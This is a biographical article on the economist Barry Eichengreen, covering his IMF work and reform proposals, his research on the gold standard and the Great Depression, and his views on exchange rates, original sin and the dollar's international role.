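# Barry Eichengreen: economic historian of money, crises and growth

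## Education, career and public roles

Barry Eichengreen (born 1952) is an American economist and economic historian who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. He studies the international monetary system: how countries tie their currencies together, pay one another and lend across borders, and what happens when those arrangements fail. He made his name with *Golden Fetters* (1992), a book on how the gold standard spread and deepened the Great Depression. Under the gold standard, countries fixed their currencies to a set weight of gold and so to one another. He has also written at length about the dollar as a reserve currency, one that foreign central banks hold and that is widely used in international trade and finance.

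Eichengreen's readers include central bankers, investors and journalists, partly because he writes books, which few economists do, and partly because the problems he studies keep recurring. Sniderman (2013), in *Interview with Barry Eichengreen*, introduced him to readers of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland as a historian who takes care to connect the past to the present. In the interview, Eichengreen warned against doing this mechanically. He asked readers to imagine quotation marks around the word "lessons" whenever he used it, because history, like economic theory, is a way of structuring thought, not a source of ready answers. The economist Paul Krugman (2025) remarked that Eichengreen's work on crises seemed "more relevant than ever" in *Paul Krugman in Conversation with Barry Eichengreen*, recorded two days after President Trump announced that he was firing a governor of the Federal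 Reserve, the American central bank.

### Training in two disciplines

Eichengreen earned his first degree at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 1974. He then went to Yale, where he earned a master's degree in economics (1976), an M.Phil. in economics (1977), a master's degree in history (1978) and a doctorate in economics (1979). These dates come from *Barry Eichengreen*, a CV on the website of the Brussels think tank Bruegel. He taught at Harvard from 1980 to 1986, as assistant and then associate professor, before moving to Berkeley, his hometown. The CV lists the Berkeley post from 1986, while his official biography, also titled *Barry Eichengreen*, says he has taught there since 1987; he may have been appointed in 1986 and begun teaching the next year. In 1994 he took up a chair that made him professor of political science as well as economics, and since 1999 he has held the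 George C. Pardee and Helen N. Pardee chair in both subjects.

Eichengreen described his turn to history as part calculation and part labour of love in a 2023 interview on the podcast Top Traders Unplugged, in the episode *Essential Perspectives on the Fed, Inflation and Economic Crises*. He recalled noticing early on that other economists were better at mathematics, but that he "could mine the historical angle better than they could".

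Few American students in the 1970s took much interest in international economics, but Eichengreen's parents had come from Europe, and he credits them with his early awareness of "a big world out there". His father, whose university studies were cut short by the events of the 1930s, kept at home a paperback of Karl Polanyi's *The Great Transformation*, a book about how markets and politics affect each other. In *The Gold Standard of Economic Historians*, an episode of the podcast Human Centered from Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, Eichengreen recalled trying to make sense of the book as a child and teenager. He later drew on it in his own work. Asked on the podcast for a common thread in his writing, he doubted there was one, then suggested the interaction of economics and politics and mentioned his posts in both departments.

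At Yale, Eichengreen found models for combining economic history with international economics. Carlos Díaz-Alejandro, a member of his dissertation committee, did so in work on Latin America. Charles Kindleberger had done something similar for the 1930s in *The World in Depression* (1973), which treated the slump as a global event. Most American accounts treated the United States as a closed economy, barely touched by foreign trade and finance, and Eichengreen told Sniderman that this had struck him even as a student. The most influential of those accounts was Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz's *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963). In Macro Hive's *Barry Eichengreen on Dollar Dominance, Crypto Hype and Reforming International Finance*, he still names both that book and Kindleberger's among those that influenced him.

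Early in his career, in about 1977, Eichengreen presented a model of how a tariff affects the dollar's exchange rate. Paul Krugman, then a young assistant professor in the audience, stood up, took the chalk and wrote a better one on the blackboard. Eichengreen needed about three more years to make his own version publishable.

The collapse of the postwar system of fixed exchange rates, two jumps in oil prices and the Latin American government debt crisis of the 1980s sustained this interest. In 1984–85, when nobody knew how the Latin American crisis would end, Eichengreen and the economist Richard Portes began studying the government debt crisis of the 1930s, whose outcome they could examine. Much of Eichengreen's later work also starts with a present difficulty and compares it with an older one, asking where the two differ as well as where they match.

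### The IMF and the Asian crisis

In July 1997 Eichengreen went to Washington as senior policy adviser at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors its member countries' economies and lends to governments short of foreign currency. He expected to be "the wise academic who counseled the young researchers", but the Asian financial crisis began that month. Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea had borrowed heavily in foreign currency while fixing their currencies to the dollar. When money flowed out, they had to give up those fixed rates, and their currencies fell. A weaker currency makes a country's exports cheaper, but it also raises the local cost of every dollar the country owes, and banks and firms that had not insured themselves against this could go bankrupt.

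Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, blamed hedge funds, private investment funds that face few legal restrictions and often bet with borrowed money. He named the financier George Soros and demanded that the IMF investigate. The Fund gave the job to Eichengreen, who travelled with a team of economists to question hedge funds, the firms that booked their trades, and the regulators. *Hedge Funds and Financial Market Dynamics* (Jansen, Mathieson and colleagues, 1998), which Eichengreen co-wrote, presented the results. The main conclusion, as he later summarised it for Human Centered, was that hedge funds are nothing special, because investment banks and commercial banks also bet against a fixed exchange rate when they see a chance of breaking it. The team also made discoveries that he says he cannot reveal.

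Not all officials in the region were persuaded. In *The Impact of Hedge Funds on Financial Markets*, the Reserve Bank of Australia agreed that the statistics pointed to the withdrawal of commercial bank loans as a major external cause, but reported that most people in the region thought hedge funds had made the crisis larger. Eichengreen acknowledged in 1999 that the charges should be taken seriously because there was so little public information about the funds' trades. An inquiry that relied on interviews, some of them with the accused, could make the charge less plausible but could hardly rule it out.

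Malaysia meanwhile imposed capital controls, legal limits on moving money across its borders. Eichengreen doubts that many countries could do the same today. Traders find ways around the rules, and governments that have opened their markets seldom want to close them again. He was more favourable to a milder measure that applies to money coming in, and he included it in the programme he proposed after leaving the Fund.

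### Proposals for reform

Eichengreen set out the programme in two papers, *Policymaking in an Integrated World*, which he wrote for a Boston Fed conference in June 1999, and *Strengthening the International Financial Architecture* (1999). In the second, he grouped the reforms under discussion around four "pillars": international standards in areas such as accounting, bankruptcy and bank supervision; taxes on short-term foreign borrowing; more flexible exchange rates; and new clauses in bond contracts.

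The tax and the flexible rates were both meant to curb short-term foreign debt, which he considered the most reliable warning sign of a crisis in a developing economy. He modeled the tax on Chile's system, which required foreign lenders to leave some money at the central bank without interest. Such a charge falls most heavily on short-term loans. Critics pointed to evasion and to the lack of evidence that Chile had borrowed less overall. Eichengreen answered that the purpose was to lengthen the average loan, that there was compelling evidence of this effect, and that a tax can have it even when some people evade it.

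His case for flexible exchange rates is that firms learn to insure against currency changes when the rate moves every day. A government defending a fixed rate has to insist that it will never change, so no company's finance chief wins praise for buying such insurance. By October he was giving more weight to the objection that lenders dislike fluctuating currencies and that insurance may become more expensive as the swings widen. A country might then become safer mainly by borrowing less, and grow more slowly as a result.

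Many international bonds required every holder to consent before a government in trouble could change the terms, so an investor could buy up the debt, refuse any deal and threaten to sue. Eichengreen wanted contracts with clauses that let a majority decide. Opponents replied that easier renegotiation would tempt governments to default, and that lenders would charge all of them more. He and Ashoka Mody tested this on about 2,000 bonds from the 1990s, comparing those under British law, which generally had such clauses, with those under New York law, which did not. On average, borrowing costs barely differed, but governments and firms from highly rated countries paid less with the clauses, and those from poorly rated countries paid more. The opponents were thus right about the weakest borrowers, and Eichengreen accepted that these would need other help, such as debt relief.

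He also acknowledged that the 1988 international rules on bank capital had treated loans of less than a year to banks outside the rich countries as much safer than longer ones, which encouraged the kind of lending that went wrong in Asia.

### What he holds against the IMF

Eichengreen wants a stronger IMF, unlike critics who would abolish it. During the euro crisis, he urged the G20 governments to expand its resources and role in *The IMF must be empowered now*. His oldest complaint is about who controls it. In the Boston paper, he called its decisions "excessively politicized" and cited the charge that Washington had pressed it to keep lending to Russia in 1997–98 after reform there had gone off track. He also thought the IMF was too willing to support unsustainable exchange rates, and he feared that investors were learning from ever-larger rescues to lend carelessly and expect someone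 else to repay them.

He modelled his remedy on central banking. The Fund's executive directors, whom member governments choose, would no longer take instructions from those governments. They would have an explicit mandate, vote openly and explain their votes, and a large majority of a committee of the members could dismiss them. Ordinary loans would return to the old ceiling of 100 per cent of a country's quota (the share it subscribes) in one year and 300 per cent over three. He expected many readers to find the independent board "quixotic", a word he used a few months later for two other economists' plan for a World Financial Authority.

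Eichengreen and Woods (2016), in *The IMF's Unmet Challenges*, compared the Fund to a football referee, whose authority depends on whether the players think it competent and impartial. Eichengreen and Ngaire Woods, a scholar of global governance at Oxford, found it wanting on four counts:

- **Warnings.** The Fund missed the American subprime crisis, the global crisis and the Greek debt crisis. In August 2006 its staff thought Ireland's financial system well placed to withstand a fall in house prices. In May 2009 they projected a Greek budget deficit of at least 6 per cent of GDP, less than half of what the new government admitted by the end of the year.
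- **Loan conditions.** Nobody has settled how many conditions to attach, or why a government should keep promises that it does not believe in.
- **Debt.** The Fund tends to go on lending to governments that cannot repay, which gives private investors time to get out and makes the eventual restructuring costlier.
- **Governance.** Some members have too much say, and others too little.

The evidence for unequal treatment is mixed. Governments may ask the Fund to cut passages from its published reports on them. In 2014 it made cuts in 23 per cent of the reports on advanced economies, 26 per cent of those on emerging markets and 8 per cent of those on developing countries, so the figures do not show that rich countries alone were favoured. Stronger evidence comes from a survey by the Fund's internal evaluators, in which nearly 60 per cent of the responding mission chiefs who had worked on advanced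 countries acknowledged pressure to soften their reports.

In a 2016 column excerpted in DeLong's *Must-Read* (2016), Eichengreen wrote that IMF staff had favoured restructuring Greek debt in 2010, but that the European Commission and the European Central Bank, which supplied two-thirds of the money, overruled them. He concluded, "He who has the largest wallet speaks with the loudest voice."

By the Fund's eightieth anniversary, he was also criticizing its widening agenda. In *Unlocking IMF Reform* (Project Syndicate, 2024), he objected that it had moved into gender equity and climate change, where he said its economists lacked expertise. He also called on the United States to give up its veto and on members to stop reserving the top job for a European. In 1999 he had defended the Fund's work on accounting and bankruptcy law against critics who wanted it to stick to budgets and money. In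 both cases he seems to judge a subject by how directly it affects financial stability. His view of lending did change. He had proposed a ceiling in 1999, but now wanted to separate the size of loans from an "anachronistic quota system".

### Teaching and honours

Eichengreen runs the Berkeley Economic History Lab, which trains young economists to use history in work that bears on policy. Explaining the lab's purpose in INET's video interview *Why Economics Needs History*, he said that theorists and historians once took one another seriously as scholars, but that the profession now largely neglects historical research. He partly blames fellow economists for the rift. He told Human Centered that economists of the 1960s and 1970s claimed that only their methods could settle historical questions, and that historians responded by leaving economic questions alone.

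The best known of his doctoral students is Lisa Cook, whose dissertation he supervised at Berkeley in 1997. In August 2025 Trump announced that he was firing her as a Federal Reserve governor over allegations about mortgage documents. Eichengreen told Krugman that he knew nothing of the documents, but knew her to be careful and ethical. He also writes with former students, including Ganesh Natraj of Warwick Business School, who worked with him on a study of bettors on the prediction market Polymarket. The bettors expected lower interest rates soon and higher inflation later if Trump removed the Federal Reserve's chairman.

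The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected Eichengreen in 1997. According to the Cato Institute's profile page, *Barry Eichengreen*, he is a past president of the Economic History Association and received the International Schumpeter Society's Schumpeter Prize in 2010. He won teaching awards from the Economic History Association in 2002 and from Berkeley's social science division in 2004. He convened the Bellagio Group of academics and officials until 2020.

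### The Project Syndicate column

Since 2003 Eichengreen has written for Project Syndicate, which supplies opinion columns to newspapers around the world. His author page there listed 200 commentaries by December 2024, or nine to ten a year. In the last months of that year he wrote about the Biden administration's economic record, Germany's outdated institutions, relations between the United States and China, and the idea of a BRICS currency to rival the dollar.

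A column is good evidence of what Eichengreen thought and recommended on a given date, but weaker evidence that he was right. His 2024 column on the IMF has under a thousand words and no data, whereas his article with Woods has 24 pages, cites its sources and includes figures that a reader can use against its argument, as with the deleted passages. In their bond study, he and Mody had to account for the fact that borrowers choose which law to issue under, a complication that newspaper readers would never hear about. Columns also appear while events are still unfolding, and they tend to offer advice. The same caution applies to his columns on artificial intelligence, a subject further from the monetary history on which he built his reputation.

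## The gold standard, the Great Depression and the lessons of crises

In *Golden Fetters*, a title taken from John Maynard Keynes, Eichengreen argued that the gold standard turned an American monetary tightening into a worldwide one, and then stopped governments from doing much about it. Friedman and Schwartz's earlier account of the Great Depression was largely about the United States, where the Federal Reserve raised interest rates to curb stock-market speculation and then let banks fail. But the economies of Canada, Germany, Poland, Argentina, Brazil and Australia turned down before the American economy did, and the American rate rises were not large by later standards.

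### Why gold worked before 1914

The gold standard had operated for decades before the First World War without a slump on the scale of the Great Depression. In Eichengreen's view, the prewar system had rested on credibility and on cooperation between central banks, and no single country had ever run it. He disagreed with Charles Kindleberger, who argued that the Bank of England had managed the system before the war, and that afterward Britain was too weak to do so and the United States unwilling.

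Credibility meant that investors trusted Britain, France and Germany to defend their gold reserves. When one of these currencies weakened, investors bought it, expecting a profit once the central bank raised interest rates and the exchange rate recovered. Because their buying supported the currency, the central bank had to do much less itself. Eichengreen traced this confidence partly to politics in *The gold standard and the great depression*. Nobody had a well-developed theory of how monetary policy could reduce unemployment, and many of the people whom tight money put out of work could not vote. Governments also balanced their budgets as a rule, so they seldom had a large deficit to close when gold began to flow out.

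Cooperation mattered most in emergencies, when the leading central banks and governments lent to whichever of them was in trouble. Some historians object that central banks rarely cooperated before 1913, and that their cooperation in the 1920s made things worse. In 1927 the Federal Reserve cut interest rates, partly to help Britain stay on gold, and the Wall Street boom grew out of control. Eichengreen (2002), in *Still Fettered After All These Years*, replied that he had meant emergency help, not the routine setting of interest rates. He also thought the critics overstated the foreign motive for the 1927 cut, since American industry and farming were weak at the time.

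The First World War weakened the credibility and international cooperation that had supported the gold standard. Many more people could now vote, and investors had reason to wonder whether an elected government facing mass unemployment would keep raising interest rates. War debts and reparations divided the countries that needed to help one another. When Austria and Germany ran short of reserves in 1931, the Bank of France hesitated to lend, and quarrels over reparations, German battleships and a proposed Austro-German customs union delayed other aid.

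### How a loss of gold spread

In 1928 and 1929, higher American interest rates kept money in the United States that had been flowing to Europe and Latin America. With exchange rates fixed and capital free to move, other central banks could not set interest rates to suit their own economies, a constraint known as the policy trilemma. They had to follow the Federal Reserve, and if investors doubted a country's commitment to gold, its central bank had to raise rates further. Meanwhile, France was drawing in gold for separate reasons, and its central bank was reluctant to expand credit to match.

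A small example, with invented numbers, shows why losing gold was so painful. Suppose that the law requires a central bank to hold gold worth 40 per cent of its banknotes, as American law did. The bank has 400 million in gold and 1,000 million in notes, exactly the minimum. Nervous investors now exchange 40 million in notes for gold:

| Illustrative figures, in millions | Gold | Notes | Gold as a share of notes |
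|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 400 | 1,000 | 40% |
| After investors withdraw 40 in gold | 360 | 960 | 37.5% |
| After the bank restores the legal minimum | 360 | 900 | 40% |
| After a one-fifth devaluation, at the new limit | 450 | 1,125 | 40% |

To get back to 40 per cent, the bank must take another 60 million in notes out of circulation by selling bonds or calling in loans, which raises interest rates. A loss of 40 million in gold has therefore forced it to shrink the currency by 100 million. If the country that received the gold issued 100 million in new notes, the world would have as much money as before. If it locked the gold away, as France tended to do, no new notes would offset the contraction. The last row shows how devaluation relieves the pressure. Once the country cuts its currency's gold value by a fifth, the same gold is worth 450 million and can back 1,125 million in notes.

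Many central banks held pounds and dollars alongside gold, and they made the squeeze worse by exchanging these currencies for gold when they began to fear a devaluation. This drained gold from London and New York, where the central banks then had to raise interest rates. The Belgian central bank kept its pounds at Britain's request and took heavy losses when Britain devalued. Eichengreen calculated that the total reserves of 24 countries, excluding Britain and the United States, fell from 1.60 times their gold holdings at the end of 1929 to 1.23 times two years later. Other things equal, that would have cut their money supplies by 23 per cent. In the United States, most of the damage came from the banking system, as depositors withdrew cash and banks called in loans.

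In *The Gold Standard and the Great Depression*, Eichengreen and Temin (1997) argued that governments put up with this because of a pervasive "mentality" among leaders and central bankers, which mass politics eventually defeated. They also declared the riddle of the Depression essentially solved. Eichengreen told Human Centered that this was "a bit immodest". He said that Peter Temin, who liked to keep things simple, had pushed him to blame bad policy more than deeper weaknesses in the world economy. In his own books, Eichengreen discusses those weaknesses, such as the imbalance between farming and manufacturing, at greater length.

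### Did the countries that left gold recover faster?

If gold was the constraint, countries that dropped it early should have done better. Eichengreen and the economist Jeffrey Sachs tested this in *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s* (1984, published in a journal in 1985). They compared changes in the currency's gold value and in industrial production between 1929 and 1935 for ten European countries: Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. They stopped at 1935 because every country had devalued by the next year and rearmament was beginning to drive growth.

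For every ten percentage points that a currency lost against gold, industrial production in 1935 was about seven points higher relative to 1929. The line that Eichengreen and Sachs fitted to the data puts industrial production at about 113 per cent of its 1929 level for a country whose currency had lost 41 per cent of its gold value, as Britain's had, and at about 85 per cent for one whose currency had lost nothing, like France's. Exchange rates accounted for a little over half of the variation between countries. Countries that devalued also tended to have lower real wages, stronger exports and lower central bank interest rates, as the theory predicted.

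The calculation covers only ten countries and has only one explanatory variable. It leaves out government spending and taxes, for which most countries had no adequate measure. The cases were not all independent, since many of Britain's trading partners followed it in devaluing. Germany and Belgium were far from the fitted line. Eichengreen and Sachs attributed this to Germany's capital controls, which worked much like a devaluation, and to Belgium's late devaluation, in 1935. Those explanations are reasonable, but they came after the results were known. Eichengreen and Sachs left the United States out of the sample because they thought the Depression had largely started there.

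They had a better answer to the suspicion that recovery made devaluation possible, because every devaluation in the annual figures came before the recovery began. Events of the 1920s also strongly influenced whether countries chose to devalue. The French, who had lived through severe inflation and currency crises, would not consider devaluing until 1936, whereas Britain had returned to its prewar gold value in 1925 and abandoned it with little regret in 1931. Both points make the comparison stronger evidence than a correlation alone, although the events of the 1920s could have affected recovery in other ways.

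Devaluation had a bad name because it seemed to help one country by taking trade from its neighbours. Eichengreen and Sachs partly agreed with this criticism. Countries that devalued gained gold, which in the two economists' model means they hurt those that had not. But if all had devalued together and issued more money against their revalued gold, interest rates would have fallen everywhere and all could have gained. Universal tariffs, by contrast, were likely to leave everyone worse off. In *The Slide to Protectionism in the Great Depression* (2009), Eichengreen and Irwin later found that countries still on gold had turned to tariffs, import quotas and exchange controls more than those that had left it.

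Later studies extended the link between devaluation and recovery to Latin America. The role of wages is less certain. A 17-country comparison by Harold Cole, Lee Ohanian and Ron Leung found that by 1933 output had fallen much more in the United States, and much less in France, the Netherlands and Switzerland, than the rise in real wages would predict. Eichengreen blamed the banking collapse for the extra fall in American output. He could not fully explain the other three countries' performance, which he called a mystery.

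### Was the Federal Reserve constrained?

Eichengreen and Sachs left out the United States, the hardest country for their argument because it had massive gold reserves. Bordo, Choudhri and Schwartz (1999), in *Was Expansionary Monetary Policy Feasible During the Great Contraction?*, accepted that gold constrained small open economies but denied that it constrained the Federal Reserve. They simulated large bond purchases, which put new money into the banking system, in two periods: October 1930 to February 1931 and September 1931 to January 1932. In both simulations, the purchases prevented the banking panics without endangering the dollar's link to gold. They also concluded that purchases in 1930 would have prevented the international crises that followed, which would make the Federal Reserve, not gold, mainly responsible.

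In the spring of 1932 the Federal Reserve bought $1 billion of bonds, which provides a real test of whether gold constrained it. If it did, investors should have begun to expect a devaluation. Hsieh and Romer (2006), in *Was the Federal Reserve Constrained by the Gold Standard*, looked for signs of that expectation in forward exchange rates (prices agreed now for currency delivered later) and in interest rate differences between countries. They found almost none, and little fear of an attack on the dollar in the financial press or the Federal Reserve's records. An earlier version, *Was the Federal Reserve Fettered?* (2001), attributed the end of the purchases that summer to a faulty understanding of monetary policy and disputes among the twelve regional reserve banks.

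Eichengreen replies that the simulation assumes away the danger. It lets gold drain out in proportion to the new money, but in a speculative attack investors all rush for the gold at once when reserves look low. On 1932, he asked how much trading lay behind the forward rates and suggested that the purchases may have stopped before fear of devaluation could show up in prices. He could also point to October 1931, when the New York reserve bank responded to Britain's departure from gold by raising its discount rate two percentage points in about a week, in the middle of a depression, to protect the dollar. Eichengreen (2013), in *Does the Federal Reserve Care About the Rest of the World?*, took this as clear evidence of its priorities.

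Eichengreen still maintains that the Federal Reserve had little "free gold", meaning gold beyond what the law required, in 1932. This is the weaker part of his case because, by his own account, a law of February 1932 removed the free-gold problem before the Fed made its large bond purchases. For that spring and summer, he has to rely on fear of a speculative attack on the dollar, for which Hsieh and Romer found little evidence. His case is stronger for the last months of 1931 and for early 1933, when the spare reserves ran out.

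By 2002 Eichengreen had conceded that gold mattered less in the United States than banking crises and the failure to stop them. This weakens part of his explanation of the Depression there, but barely affects his account of Europe and Latin America, where governments were short of gold.

### *Hall of Mirrors* and the crisis of 2008

Some of the officials who responded to the 2008 financial crisis had contributed to this literature. Ben Bernanke, chairman of the Federal Reserve, had reviewed *Golden Fetters* in *The world on a cross of gold* (1993). Christina Romer, who had disputed the book's account of 1932, headed President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2015), Eichengreen asked what their generation had learned from the 1930s and what they had missed by relying on those lessons.

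The lessons of the Depression helped policymakers a good deal after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Governments promised to let no other major financial institution collapse, raised spending and cut taxes. Central banks lent freely, including to one another, and most countries avoided raising tariffs. American unemployment peaked at 10 per cent, compared with 25 per cent in the Depression, and hundreds of banks failed rather than thousands.

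But regulators had learned from the same history to watch ordinary banks, because those were the banks that failed in the 1930s. By 2008 much of the lending took place elsewhere, among the investment banks, hedge funds and money market funds that economists call the shadow banking system. Deposit insurance, a reform of the 1930s, did not cover them. Lehman took no deposits, so officials could imagine that its failure would not set off a run, but money market funds held its short-term debt. Investors pulled their money out of these funds, and the panic spread to the investment banks that owned them.

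Officials said afterwards that they had lacked the legal power to rescue Lehman or to close it in an orderly way. Eichengreen considers their failure to obtain that power the worst policy mistake of the crisis, since the rescue of another investment bank, Bear Stearns, had given them six months' warning. The Depression again offered a precedent, as the American agency set up in 1932 to deal with troubled banks could not put capital into insolvent ones until Congress changed the law in the panic of 1933.

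The recovery was also slower than it might have been. From 2010 the United States and Europe turned to cutting deficits. Greece had to make spending cuts and tax increases worth 11 per cent of GDP over three years, and in 2011 the European Central Bank raised interest rates twice. The American economy grew by about 2 per cent a year from 2010 to 2013, compared with 8 per cent from 1933 to 1937. Eichengreen warns against making too much of that gap, because an economy that has fallen further has more lost output to recover.

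Eichengreen also thinks that the early success of the response to the 2008 crisis weakened reform. The collapse of the 1930s discredited the old financial system so thoroughly that Congress could restructure it. The 2008 rescue let the banks survive, regroup and lobby, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 strengthened the existing system instead of replacing it. The argument is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two crises.

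### When does an analogy fit?

Eichengreen told Sniderman that people who use historical analogies should consider several and test how well each fits the case at hand. His model is President Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. According to one historian, Harry Truman had thought about Korea only in terms of Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler in 1938, and so was inclined to react aggressively. Kennedy's advisers had him also think about Sarajevo in 1914, where a local crisis grew into a world war. Eichengreen said that economists in 2008 turned to the Depression as an analogy just as instinctively, when they could also have looked at the panics of 1873 and 1907. He allowed that fear of another Depression might have led to overreaction.

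His clearest example of a bad fit comes from the euro crisis. Supporters of budget cuts pointed out that Ireland and the Netherlands had reduced their deficits in the 1980s and kept growing. But both were small countries that could let their currencies fall and export more to a growing world economy. In the early 2010s, most of Europe was cutting at once, world growth was weak, and euro members had no currency of their own to devalue.

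This is a sensible test, but it is much easier to apply in hindsight. An official in 2007 would already have had to know how much depended on money market funds to see that the 1930s were a poor guide to the danger. Eichengreen admits that specialists in the Depression did no better than anyone else at foreseeing the crisis. Having several analogies also does not settle which to follow. By 2010 European policymakers had at least two in mind, the unemployment of the 1930s and the German hyperinflation of 1923, and he thinks they followed the wrong one.

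In a review essay on *Hall of Mirrors*, the business historian Per Hansen (2015) admired the book but doubted that it had proved its point about the power of memory. He found only one case in which Eichengreen documented a policymaker seeing the crisis through the 1930s. This was Bernanke's speech for Friedman's ninetieth birthday in 2002, in which he apologised for the Federal Reserve's part in the Depression and promised not to repeat it. Elsewhere Eichengreen tends to infer the influence of history from policy that was consistent with it. Hansen also complained that Eichengreen says little about power or about whose interests the policies served. Eichengreen suggests that the urge to cut budgets and let firms fail may be a human instinct, but Hansen thought it at least as likely to be a story that suits particular groups. If so, choosing better precedents would not have been enough to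 prevent the turn to austerity.

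## Exchange rates, the dollar and other world currencies

In *Globalizing Capital* (1996, later revised), Eichengreen extended his account of the gold standard into a history of the international monetary system since the mid-nineteenth century. He used the policy trilemma and the spread of the vote to explain why governments once kept exchange rates fixed for decades and now find it hard to do so.

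### The trilemma from the gold standard to the euro

The trilemma is the rule that a country can have only two of three things: a fixed exchange rate, free capital movement and its own monetary policy. Suppose a country fixes its currency to the dollar, lets money cross its borders freely, and cuts its interest rate to 2 per cent while American rates stay at 5 per cent. Investors sell its currency to earn more in dollars. To hold the exchange rate, the central bank has to buy the currency with its dollar reserves, which eventually run out. The country must then raise interest rates again, devalue, or restrict the outflow of money, and each choice means giving up one of the three things.

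| | Fixed exchange rate | Free capital movement | Own monetary policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold standard before 1914 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bretton Woods system, 1946 to early 1970s | Yes, with occasional changes | No | Yes |
| United States and Japan today | No | Yes | Yes |
| A member of the euro | Yes, within the euro area | Yes | No |

Following Polanyi's *The Great Transformation*, Eichengreen argues that governments before 1914 could give up control of monetary policy to stay on gold because the vote was still restricted and trade unions and labour parties were weak. The United States came closest to being an exception, as the Populist movement nearly took the country off gold in the 1890s. Eichengreen describes the arrival of mass parties as the "politicization" of monetary policy. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Turning the Wheels*, found the history convincing but objected to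 the word because, he argued, the policy had always been political and the new parties only disputed whose interests it should serve.

The governments that met at Bretton Woods in 1944 wanted stable exchange rates and also the freedom to fight unemployment, so they had to accept capital controls. They tied their currencies to the dollar, which the United States tied to gold at $35 an ounce, and could change the rate if it was badly misaligned. The controls weakened as trade revived. A government that let firms pay for imports could not easily stop them from speculating, because a firm that expected a devaluation could pay foreign suppliers early and collect from foreign customers late. Postwar governments were unwilling to attempt the more intrusive policing needed to prevent this. Meanwhile, American spending on the Vietnam War and domestic programmes pushed inflation above Germany's, and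 investors moved from dollars into marks. President Nixon stopped converting dollars into gold in August 1971, and by early 1973 the main currencies were floating.

Eichengreen puts only part of the blame on the return of mobile capital, since the gold standard had combined it with fixed rates. Governments in the 1970s could in principle have done the same by setting interest rates to maintain the exchange rate, but voters would no longer put up with the resulting unemployment. Anna Schwartz, Friedman's co-author, accepted this argument and added an economic one in her review, *Globalizing Capital* (1998). She argued that a contraction falls on the private sector, which is much smaller when the public sector accounts for half of national income than when it accounts for a tenth. A loss of 5 per cent of national income, for example, would cost the private sector 10 per cent of its income in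 the first case and under 6 per cent in the second.

She dismissed Eichengreen's stress on international cooperation as "sentimentality". Nations have interests, she wrote, and a monetary system that depends on cooperation will not survive.

### Original sin

A country that lets its currency float should regain control of its monetary policy, but many poorer countries regain only part of it because they cannot borrow abroad in their own currency. Eichengreen and the economist Ricardo Hausmann called this inability "original sin", and they developed the idea with another economist, Ugo Panizza.

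Suppose a country produces 1,000 billion pesos' worth of goods and services a year and owes foreigners $50 billion. At 10 pesos to the dollar, the debt is 500 billion pesos, or 50 per cent of annual output. If the peso falls to 15 to the dollar, the same $50 billion is now 750 billion pesos, or 75 per cent of output, and at 6 per cent the yearly interest rises from 30 billion pesos to 45 billion. If the country had borrowed in pesos, it would still owe 500 billion. The lenders would bear the loss, because the dollar value of their loans would fall from $50 billion to about $33 billion.

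The example leaves out the gain to exporters, and output measured in pesos will grow as prices rise. But debt payments are due immediately, and the firms that owe them often have no dollar income, which is why devaluation did so much more harm in Asia in 1997 than in Europe in the 1930s. Dollar debt also limits what the central bank can do, because lower interest rates would help borrowers at home but weaken the currency and make the dollar debts harder to repay.

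Eichengreen, Hausmann and Panizza denied that bad policy was the main reason countries could not borrow abroad in their own currencies, since many with sound budgets and low inflation also had to borrow in dollars. The exceptions were mostly countries with large economies. The economists Morris Goldstein and Philip Turner disagreed, arguing that the real danger was a mismatch between a country's foreign-currency debts and its foreign-currency assets and income, which better policy could reduce. The two views are closer than they sound, because a government that cannot borrow abroad in pesos can still reduce the mismatch by building up dollar reserves, though it usually earns less on them than it pays on its debts.

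### What the dollar does for the United States

The United States is in the opposite position. It borrows from foreigners in dollars, while much of what Americans own abroad is in other currencies. When the dollar falls, the country's debts stay the same and its foreign assets are worth more in dollars. This is part of the "exorbitant privilege", the advantages the United States gains because the rest of the world holds and uses dollars. The phrase is usually credited to Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, France's finance minister in the early 1960s. Another French critic, the economist Jacques Rueff, complained that the Americans could run deficits "without tears". FEE, an American free-market foundation, mentioned Rueff's remark in its review of Eichengreen's *Exorbitant Privilege* (2011).

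In the book, Eichengreen distinguishes several ways the United States gains from the dollar's international role. Foreign central banks and investors want safe dollar assets, so the American government can borrow at lower interest rates. Foreigners also hold hundreds of billions of dollars in banknotes. A $100 bill costs a few cents to print, but someone abroad has to supply $100 worth of goods or services to get it.

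The third gain is that Americans earn more on their foreign investments than they pay to foreign investors. Suppose they own $20 trillion of assets abroad that return 5 per cent, and owe foreigners $25 trillion at 3 per cent. They receive $1 trillion a year and pay $750 billion, so the country collects $250 billion more than it pays out, even though it owes $5 trillion more than it owns abroad. Part of that gap is a reward for risk, because Americans hold more shares and businesses abroad, which can lose heavily in a crash, while foreigners hold more bonds.

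Eichengreen has since stressed two other benefits. He told Alex Katsomitros in *The dollar’s greatest threat is America itself* that money tends to flow into the United States when markets panic, which works as a kind of insurance, and that American financial sanctions are more effective because so many payments are in dollars.

In a passage that Andrea Boltho quoted in *The Dollar Era*, Eichengreen reported emerging economies' complaint that building up dollar reserves had obliged them to finance an American external deficit of nearly 6 per cent of GDP before the 2008 crisis. Some of President Trump's advisers complain instead that foreign demand keeps the dollar too high and hurts American exporters. Eichengreen grants that this has happened to leading currencies before, in fifteenth-century Florence, eighteenth-century Amsterdam and Britain before and after 1900. He still thinks the benefits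 are larger, and he ranks the exchange rate about tenth among the things that make American firms competitive, well below productivity and skills.

### Is there room for only one?

On the older view, the world tends to settle on a single dominant currency because of network effects, meaning that a currency is more useful to people when their customers, suppliers and lenders already use it. The standard evidence was that sterling kept its lead until after the Second World War, decades after the American economy had outgrown Britain's. The economist Robert Triffin put sterling's share of foreign exchange reserves at about 80 per cent in 1928 and 70 per cent in 1938.

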